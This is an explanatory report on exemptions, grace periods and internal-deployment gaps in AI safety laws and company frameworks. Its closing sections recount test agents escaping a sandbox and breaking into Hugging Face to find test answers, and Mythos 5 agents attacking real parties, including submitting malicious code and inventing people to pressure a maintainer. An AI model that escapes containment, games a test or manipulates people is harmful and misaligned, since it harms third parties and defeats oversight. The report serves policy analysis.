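# Exemptions, carve-outs and grace periods in AI safety policies and laws

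## What counts as an exception, and how one weakens a rule

Rules for the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from legislatures and AI companies. The laws include the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their own models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. In most of them, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as giving practical help with a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Nine of the twelve include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

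AI safety policies and laws usually have exceptions, which are provisions that free an activity, actor or period from a rule that would otherwise apply. An exception may be only one line in a definition and still leave most of the risk the rule was meant to address uncovered.

### Forms of exception

Several examples below come from California's SB 53, archived in full as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

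- A *scope exclusion* keeps an activity outside a rule from the start, often through a definition. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" so as to leave out lawful activity of the federal government.
- An *exemption* releases a class of actors or activities from a duty in a rule that otherwise covers them. A frontier developer below the $500 million line must publish a report on each new model it releases, but SB 53 does not oblige it to have a safety framework.
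- A *derogation*, or waiver, is permission to depart from a rule, given case by case. Anthropic (2026), in the published history of its framework, includes a plan from October 2024 to adjust its usual safeguards for individual partners after vetting them.
- A *grace period* is time after a rule takes effect during which some of those covered need not yet comply. Under the EU AI Act, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.
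- *Grandfathering* is lasting release from a new rule for what existed before it. The same act leaves most high-risk systems already on the market outside its new requirements unless their design changes significantly.
- An *escape clause* lets the party bound by a commitment relax it when a stated condition occurs. OpenAI's framework has one that drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported: the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

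An exception in any of these forms is *self-judged* if the party that benefits from it also assesses whether its conditions are met. Some exceptions require a *compensating safeguard*, a substitute protection in return for the relief. For example, Anthropic planned to vet partners as a compensating safeguard. Some exceptions also have an *expiry date*, when they end unless someone justifies them again.

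Whether a law uses an exemption or a scope exclusion affects what must be reported to the authorities. A frontier developer below SB 53's revenue threshold is exempt from some of the law's duties but must still report serious incidents to the state. If an activity is excluded from a law's scope, the law requires no reports about it.

### Breach, repeal and vagueness

A company can do less than a rule seems to demand without using an exception. It may breach the rule. The rule's author may repeal all or part of it for everyone. Or the rule may be so vague that almost any conduct complies with it.

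The history of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a breach, a loosened rule and a vague one. In 2024 the company finished a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval had run out, and it disclosed this minor breach in a review. It then extended the interval to six months. This was closer to a partial repeal than to an exception, since the longer interval applied to every later round. In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some of the test tasks specified in the policy, and that the text was ambiguous about whether it should have amended the policy as well.

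A true exception followed in May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy narrowed its security standard for protecting certain models from theft. The standard remained in force but no longer covered sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. Until then, a footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

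Vague wording can weaken a rule as much as many exceptions would. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model at its "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. With wording this loose, a company hardly needs an exception. A strict rule with several written exceptions may well constrain a company more than a vague rule with none, so counting exceptions is a poor way to compare frameworks.

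### Why rule-makers write exceptions

Any rule written in general terms covers some harmless cases. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. This requirement excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Without that exclusion, the developers who tested most thoroughly would file the most reports and look the most dangerous.

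California's legislature used similar reasoning for smaller companies. The act's findings, in AGORA's copy, include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to a later finding, models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary. So the legislature treated small developers as harmless in 2025 but recognized that this could change. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the key definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

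Compliance also takes time, and rushing can make it worse. Anthropic defended its three-day delay by saying it had produced better tests, and it lengthened the testing interval to avoid rushed ones. New safeguards can also require substantial resources. In August 2026 OpenAI extended close monitoring of its most capable models, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that this required roughly 20% more computing power on the monitored work. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. A law that required such a system immediately would mostly lead to breaches.

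The third reason is political. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, after the legislature passed it in 2024. SB 53 succeeded a year later without several of the provisions that had drawn the most opposition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It does not require a shutdown capability, yearly independent audits or any steps before training begins. It extends the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, where SB 1047 allowed up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These changes apply to everyone the law covers, so strictly speaking they are not exceptions. The $500 million threshold may also have eased the bill's passage, though the legislature's stated reason for it was the burden on small firms.

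How long an exception should last depends on which of these motives led to it. An exception for harmless cases can stay as long as the cases remain harmless, and one meant to give more time should end when that time is up. An exception made as a political bargain has no natural end date, so it stays until somebody reopens the bargain.

### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | What it is | Version and status |
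|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU regulation on AI, with duties for developers of general-purpose models | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689; in force since August 2024, applying in stages |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with those duties | Final text of July 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Transparency law for frontier developers | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 |
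| RAISE Act (New York) | State law on frontier models | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Company safety framework | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Company safety framework | Version 2, April 2025; OpenAI is rewriting it |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Document that OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties | May 2026 |
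| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Company safety framework | Version 3.0 in METR's list of December 2025 |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Company safety framework | In the same list, without a version number |

Company frameworks change much faster than laws. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The last of these, version 3.4, is still the newest listed on the policy's web page, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on December 2. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI in METR's list are a year old and may be out of date. The same list's entry for Anthropic was version 2.2.

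OpenAI does not appear to have adopted a successor to its April 2025 framework. It announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company decided on the rewrite after finding that its coming model, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, and after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was still using the old framework on September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*, which rates the model Critical under that framework and links to the April 2025 update. At the end of September, the company was still "working on a framework" for safety practices during training, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, but it did not present that work as the replacement. OpenAI's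 *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safeguards from early research to public release. No announcement of a version 3 had surfaced by early December, so the April 2025 framework, version 2, is still the text to read, although OpenAI considers it out of date.

The White House and AI developers also have an agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions it when discussing embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic had already committed to having them, and Amodei, its chief executive, writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". "Advocated" suggests encouragement more than obligation, but one clause from the head of one company does not settle what the accord binds anyone to do or whether it has exceptions.

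### How SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable

A company that breaks its own safety framework may lose customers, staff or reputation, but it has usually broken no law. SB 53 changed this for large frontier developers.

The act requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must address ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessment and the risks of using models internally. The company largely decides what to promise on each. If it departs from its own framework, it violates the act and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents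 can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

An exception inside a framework therefore has legal weight. A company violates its framework if it drops a safeguard that the framework promises unconditionally. But if the framework promises the safeguard unless a rival releases a comparable model without one, the company can drop it once that happens and still comply, so the Attorney General has nothing to enforce. If the company itself judges whether the condition is met, the exception would probably be even harder to challenge, because the state would have to dispute the company's judgement as well as its conduct.

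The penalty is small for the companies that face it. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, though a company could commit more than one violation. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, though they have some duties under the act.

It also matters which document a company puts forward as its framework. OpenAI chose the newer of its two, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code of Practice. In announcing it, OpenAI described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The penalty does not seem to cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

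### How much risk a small exception can carry

Suppose a share *s* of some activity is exempt from a rule, and each unit of it is *k* times as risky as a unit of the rest. Count the risk of an ordinary unit as 1. The exempt activity then contributes *sk*, the rest contributes 1 − *s*, and the exempt share of the total risk is

*sk* / (*sk* + 1 − *s*)

If a rule exempts 5% of activity and that activity is as risky as the rest (*k* = 1), it accounts for 5% of the total risk. If it is five times as risky (*k* = 5), it accounts for 21%. If *k* = 20, it accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.95), or 51%, so a rule that eliminated all risk from the activity it covered would still leave about half the total.

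Exemptions also attract activity, because compliance costs money. If activity moves until 20% of it is exempt, and *k* is still 20, the exempt part carries 4 / (4 + 0.8), or 83% of the risk. Total risk also rises from 1.95 to 4.8 units, about two and a half times as much. If the exempt cases are instead a tenth as risky as the rest, exempting 5% of activity leaves only about half a percent of the risk outside the rule, so the exception is worth making.

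These values are illustrative, and *k* is the hardest to know. It can be high because activity outside a rule tends to have fewer safeguards. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, as Constantin reported, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That was a misjudgement rather than a written exception, but the break-in did come from activity that nobody was monitoring.

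The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It assumes that activity takes on the risk level of the place it moves to. If the newcomers stay as safe as they were, the exempt share of risk rises only to 59%, and the total does not change.
- It treats risk as something that adds up smoothly over many units. Catastrophic risk may come from one model on one occasion, and then an average per unit means little.
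- It has no agreed unit. A share of models, of users and of computing power could give three different values of *s* for the same exemption.
- It ignores what the exempt activity is good for. Safety research may be risky per unit and still lower the risk of everything else.
- It does not show whether the rule works on the activity that it does cover. An exemption from a useless rule costs nothing.

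### Five questions for any exception

The calculation needs facts that the text of an exception often does not supply. Five questions help to find them.

1. *What does it cover?* The answer should name the activity, the actors and the duty from which they are free. Definitions need as much attention as the clauses that announce themselves as exceptions.
2. *What triggers it?* Some exceptions apply all the time. Others wait for an event, such as a rival's release or an emergency, and the event may be easy or hard to verify.
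3. *Who decides that the conditions hold?* It may be a regulator, a court, an outside assessor or the company that benefits.
4. *How long does it last?* An exception may end on a fixed date, end when its reason does, or have no end at all.
5. *Who can see it used?* If using an exception leaves no record that outsiders can read, nobody outside the company can estimate either *s* or *k*.

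## Models used only inside the company

Product-safety law usually applies once a company puts a product on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI law inherited this starting point, along with the assumptions that development ends before release and that the danger comes from outside users. But an AI developer can get much of a model's value without releasing it, by having staff use it to write code, analyse private data or help design the next model. If a rule's duties begin at release, they may start only after months of such internal deployment, or never start if the company doesn't release the model.

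### Fewer restrictions and wider access

A public chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and filters check users' prompts and the model's answers. Inside the company, staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permissions that customers' copies lack. Kwon and Casper list access to the company's private code and the ability to change experimental code and start training runs. Some staff can rewrite the model's instructions, so a single employee could make it act harmfully, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

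In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that internal models ran with incomplete safeguards and little scrutiny, but knew of no evidence either way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), part of a series on the dangers of the company's own models, provided some evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlighted a failure from the report, on the platforms where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the biological weapons filters and the logging on these platforms, to which about 50,000 people had access.

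An Anthropic setting for internal use ended up covering 50,000 people whom outside vendors had vetted, many of them without screening that could have stopped someone seeking a weapon. This seems to have caused little harm. Anthropic had a model search everything the contractors and staff had typed, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

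Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has widened its monitoring to cover most internal use of its frontier models as agents. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. None of the laws below specifically requires either step.

### The EU AI Act and "own use"

The EU AI Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a working application built on it. Duties for a system can begin when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supply "for own use" in the EU. A company that builds a system for its own European staff can therefore fall under the Act without selling anything. But the Act's heaviest duties on systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring and credit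 scoring, which would not usually include an in-house coding agent. The duties that address catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models, which the Act's scope article mentions only in connection with placing them on the market.

Recital 97 may close that gap. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they guide its interpretation without creating duties. Under Recital 97, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment usually fits this description, because the company has to connect the model to tools, permissions and infrastructure before staff can rely on it. The result is a system, and the company puts it into service by using it.

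An exception in the same recital weakens this argument. The duties on models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code behind a commercial chatbot seems essential to providing it, but one that only runs research experiments may not be, even if it is more dangerous. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

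They also point out that the detailed Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice is due when a developer places a model on the market. For internal-only models, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's processes, plus reports of serious incidents. This fits poorly with their reading of Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, its Model Report should be due too.

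### "Extensive" use in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house never needs the public transparency report that both laws require at deployment. AGORA's copy of SB 53 also excludes third parties who receive a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which seems to cover contractors who rate answers.

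Both laws have separate provisions on internal use, however, and most of them apply only to large developers:

- The company's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
- The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
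- The company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default under SB 53 is every three months, but a company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state in writing.
- The form for reporting a critical safety incident, which smaller frontier developers also use, must record any link to internal use.

New York's version, as Kwon and Casper analysed it in January 2026, is nearly identical, but it also requires large developers to file a statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it every two years. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

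Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, the computing power or how much the company relies on the model's output. Because the word appears in a list of subjects that the framework must address, a company can write its own strict or lax definition into its framework.

### The federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and would require them to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system, but the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer".

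The bill arguably covers a very large model that a company trains purely to automate its own research. But if the department requests the weights and the company refuses, the ban on deployment would have no effect on the company, because it never meant to deploy the model. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban provides no means of enforcement against a system that stays in its developer's custody. The department would also have to know about the model before it could request the weights.

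Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. The narrower definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill exclude that broader reading.

### Gaps in scope, timing and information

Kwon and Casper sort these problems into three gaps. The first is scope ambiguity. For example, "extensively" is undefined, and it is unclear what the EU's "own use" covers.

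The second gap comes from timing. Safety assessments usually examine a fixed version of a product, but a company can change an internal model every day because no customers need it to stay the same. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January. Throughout February, the company retrains it daily and connects it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable, even though no single change was big enough to meet the company's own criteria for a new disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice ties reassessment to changes in capability, but it leaves the developer to judge whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case.

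The third gap is that regulators depend on the company for information about an internal model. With a released model, they can also learn from users, researchers and competitors who notice what it does. This dependence makes enforcement circular, because an authority needs to know that a model exists before it can demand information about it. New York's register would identify the developers but not their internal models, and the summaries that both states receive do not include the underlying test data.

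Outside reviewers have had a similar difficulty. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

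Kwon and Casper base their analysis on the wording of the laws in January 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than a month. They show how a company could avoid scrutiny but do not document any company doing so.

### Anthropic's 30-day clock

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all of its publicly deployed models. The report has to cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within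 30 days.

The 30 days start when the company makes the determination, not when staff first use the model. If staff start using a model on March 1 and the company makes the determination on June 1, the analysis is due on July 1, after four months of use. The policy sets no time limit for making the determination.

The wording offers some protection against the gradual change that worries Kwon and Casper. Anthropic has to compare a new model with those whose risks it has analysed publicly, so several small steps since the last analysis count together. The policy also requires a Risk Report to cover any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". But Anthropic decides what counts as large-scale and fully autonomous, and a model that does most of the research under light human supervision might not qualify.

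The test for internal models omits chemical and biological weapons, although the corresponding test for public releases includes them. The omission makes sense if only trusted staff can use an internal model, but less sense if "internal" can include 50,000 contractors.

### A model with no release date

Suppose ten researchers at a company try out a new model in January. In February, engineers start using it to review code. In April, the company lets it change the software that trains other models, and by June it writes most of the company's code. The company retrains it every week and never announces a launch.

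| Text | What starts the duty | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a system into service in the EU, then Recital 97 | Duties might begin in February if European staff use it, or never if its work counts as purely internal and inessential |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Extensive internal use, for the review; the calendar, for summaries | The review could come at any point from February to June, depending on the framework; summaries of any assessments go to the state on schedule |
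| Federal bill | A government request, or deployment outside the company | Officials must first learn that the model exists; the ban on deployment never applies |
| Anthropic's policy | The company's determination about the model's risks | An analysis is due within 30 days of the determination, whenever that comes |

The scheduled summaries work best because they do not depend on anyone identifying when an experiment became a deployment. Kwon and Casper regard quarterly reports as snapshots of a changing situation. That is fair, but regular reports are more useful than a reporting requirement that may never be triggered. The summaries can, however, cover only what the company has assessed.

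Anthropic has an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" that it trains without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff nevertheless use the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web reported that Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

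Whether Model 2's risks "significantly exceed" those of earlier models depends on the measure. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The second result seems more relevant to a model that does research. The public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic covered it in its August report. But the policy also lets the company include models voluntarily, so this does not show that Model 2 met the "significantly exceed" standard. The report's table of contents lists a review process before internal deployment, which could provide the checkpoint that a drifting model otherwise lacks.

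### Laboratory-developed tests

American medicine has a much older exception for products made and used in-house. When Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad powers over medical devices in 1976, many hospital laboratories made some of their own diagnostic tests, mostly simple ones for local patients. The FDA held that these laboratory-developed tests were devices too, and no statute exempted them, but the agency chose not to enforce most of its requirements on them. A laboratory could generally design a test and run it on its own premises without the FDA permission that a manufacturer often needed to sell a similar test kit to other laboratories.

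The laboratories did have some supervision. Under a 1988 federal law, inspectors check their staff, equipment and procedures. But laboratories can offer a new test without inspectors first checking whether its results reliably indicate a patient's condition.

The practice then spread beyond the cases that had justified it. Companies built large businesses on genetic and cancer tests that each ran in a single laboratory, which could receive samples from the whole country and send results to doctors everywhere. An internal AI model can similarly affect people outside the company through the code it writes for public products.

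Theranos, a Californian company that promised to run many tests on a few drops of blood, used this exception. From 2013 it collected samples in Walgreens pharmacies and tested them in its own laboratories, so it could sell most of its tests without FDA review. The FDA cleared only one of them, for herpes, in 2015. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed serious problems with the technology that October, and in 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its Edison machines. The exception only partly explains what happened, since Theranos also deceived its investors, and a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of fraud in 2022. Inspectors working under the 1988 law found the failings at its California laboratory, but only after patients had received unreliable results.

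The FDA drafted plans to regulate these tests in 2014, set them aside two years later, and issued a final rule in May 2024. The rule added a few words to a definition so that diagnostic products counted as devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA planned to phase in its requirements over four years and to exempt tests already on the market from review. Laboratory associations sued, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for eastern Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that laboratory-developed tests are professional services and not devices under the 1976 law. The FDA did not appeal, and it restored the old wording that September.

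By the time the case was decided, laboratories had relied on the FDA's restraint for almost fifty years. The decision depended on what the statute covered, not on how risky the tests had become. AI regulators could face the same obstacle. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" to cover only third-party access, so an agency that later wanted to apply the release duties to internal models would probably need a new law.

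### The case for lighter treatment

Laboratories had good reasons to want freedom from FDA requirements. In February 2020, while the government's coronavirus test kits were faulty, the FDA's emergency requirements kept many laboratories from using their own tests. The agency relaxed its policy at the end of that month.

AI developers can make a similar argument about delay. They have to run a model to find out what it can do, so a rule that required a full assessment before any internal use would block the tests the assessment depends on. Anthropic's August report was 186 pages long, and writing a document like that for every exploratory model would take safety staff a great deal of time. Kwon and Casper accept that lawmakers could burden legitimate work and discourage useful experiments if they define research too narrowly. Detailed disclosures could also leak trade secrets.

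An internal model normally has fewer users than a public one, and the company knows who they are. If the company really does limit access, each internal use should therefore carry less risk of misuse by strangers, such as someone seeking help with a weapon, than each public use.

Sabotage by the model itself, however, is a greater danger in internal use than in external use. Anthropic's policy says this danger applies most, in the near term, to systems "extensively used within major AI companies", where they could manipulate the training of their successors. Anthropic's August report says catastrophic harm from misalignment is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. The model that broke into Hugging Face was also one that OpenAI had not released. There is a fair case for letting vetted staff work without the refusals and filters that the public gets, but not for dropping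 monitoring, limits on what the model can access, or reports to a regulator, because those protections matter most where the model has the widest access.

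## Exemptions for research and testing

People who work on AI call at least three different activities research:

- *Academic study* produces knowledge for others to read and use. A university group might train small models to learn how they store facts.
- *Pre-release testing* measures what a new model can do, including dangerous things, so that its developer can choose safeguards.
- *AI-driven development* uses models to build commercial AI. Anthropic's staff do this when they have the unreleased Model 2 generate training data.

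The same engineers may do all three on the same computers, so an exemption written for one activity can easily shelter another.

### What the written exemptions cover

The EU AI Act has two scope exclusions for research. One, Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion has no end date and requires no application. It covers academic study but not a company's tests of a model it plans to sell.

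AI-driven development is a harder case. A company could train a model solely to do AI research and call the work scientific. Recital 25 of the Act counts against this because it deals with "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that "scientific" has a narrower meaning, and because it keeps other AI systems under the Act even when people use them for research.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This clearly covers pre-release testing. When a company uses one AI model to build another, the exemption covers the model being built, but perhaps not the one building it, which the company may already have put into service for its own use.

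The exclusion in Article 2(8) has two limits. Other EU law still applies, including rules on hacking and data protection. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A trial of a hiring tool on real applicants meets that definition. A hacking test that accidentally reaches the real internet probably does not, because the model's intended purpose does not include attacking strangers.

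If a developer never plans to release a model, the period before release has no obvious end. However, Article 52 suggests that the largest general-purpose models are not free of obligations during that period. Their developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's computing threshold, which can happen during training.

New York's exemption depends on who does the research. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they engage in academic research. Later amendments rewrote much of the act to follow California's approach and appear to keep this exclusion. The exclusion has little practical effect, since no university is known to have trained a model above the act's threshold of 10^26 operations.

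| Activity | Outside the EU Act under Article 2(6)? | Outside the EU Act under Article 2(8)? | Outside the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic study | Yes, if research is the sole purpose | Yes, before release or use | Yes, at accredited colleges and universities |
| Pre-release testing | No, for a commercial model | Yes, except in real-world conditions | No |
| AI-driven development | Probably not | Yes for the new model; perhaps not for the model that builds it | No |

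### Why tests get lighter rules

The argument for exempting tests has three premises:

1. Somebody has to measure a model's dangerous abilities. Otherwise its developer cannot know which safeguards it needs.
2. Measuring them requires lower safeguards. If a filter blocks every hacking request, the test shows how good the filter is and leaves open what the model could do without it.
3. The setting contains the risk. The model works on isolated computers against simulated targets, so its attacks hurt nobody.

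If all three hold, the rules for products would add cost to a test without making anyone safer.

The need for measurement is hard to dispute, since companies' safety frameworks depend on it. But only some safeguards interfere with measurement. Testers have to turn off refusals and filters that would hide an ability, but they can leave on a monitor that watches the model and alerts staff, because it need not change the score. Two events in July 2026 provide evidence on whether the test setting contains the risk.

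### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. Copies of the models worked as agents, which act through software tools, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal service. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, looking for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

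In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests. Its products have filters, instructions to stay within bounds and, in some products, a second model that reviews risky actions. The test involved in the incident had none of these. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had intentionally left safeguards off because the test was about hacking.

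That reason explains the missing filters but not the missing monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, which it considered the riskiest uses, but it did not run them on this test. The company later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate probably overstates how well they would have worked, because OpenAI had since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Even so, it could have done some monitoring without compromising the test.

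Staff also missed several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led responders to the hacking test and to the message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service. They blocked the known routes, and testing resumed on July 7.
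- On July 8, agents reached the internet again.

The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know how significant the message board was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

OpenAI had tested this sandbox and believed it was secure. Relying on containment means assuming that the model cannot break out, but developers run hacking tests because they do not yet know how well the model can break into things. Greater uncertainty about this ability makes the test more necessary and the sandbox alone less dependable.

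OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's concerns about Astra had also added urgency.

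The new rules require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the break-in, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. Astra must be monitored whenever it uses tools. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet directly, and other research gets access case by case. The rules add the monitoring that was missing but still let OpenAI run hacking tests without its filters.

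### The UK test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated hacking exercises 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It turned off the developers' filters and left internet access open so that agents could work as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations.

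Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

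The activity began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the agents themselves as they worked. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models. It kept that exception as better models made the activity more dangerous, and says it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough.

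Clearer instructions might have helped. The agents' prompt named the networks they could attack and several that were off limits, but it did not explain how they could use the internet (OpenAI, 2026). Later experiments give reason to doubt that instructions would be enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

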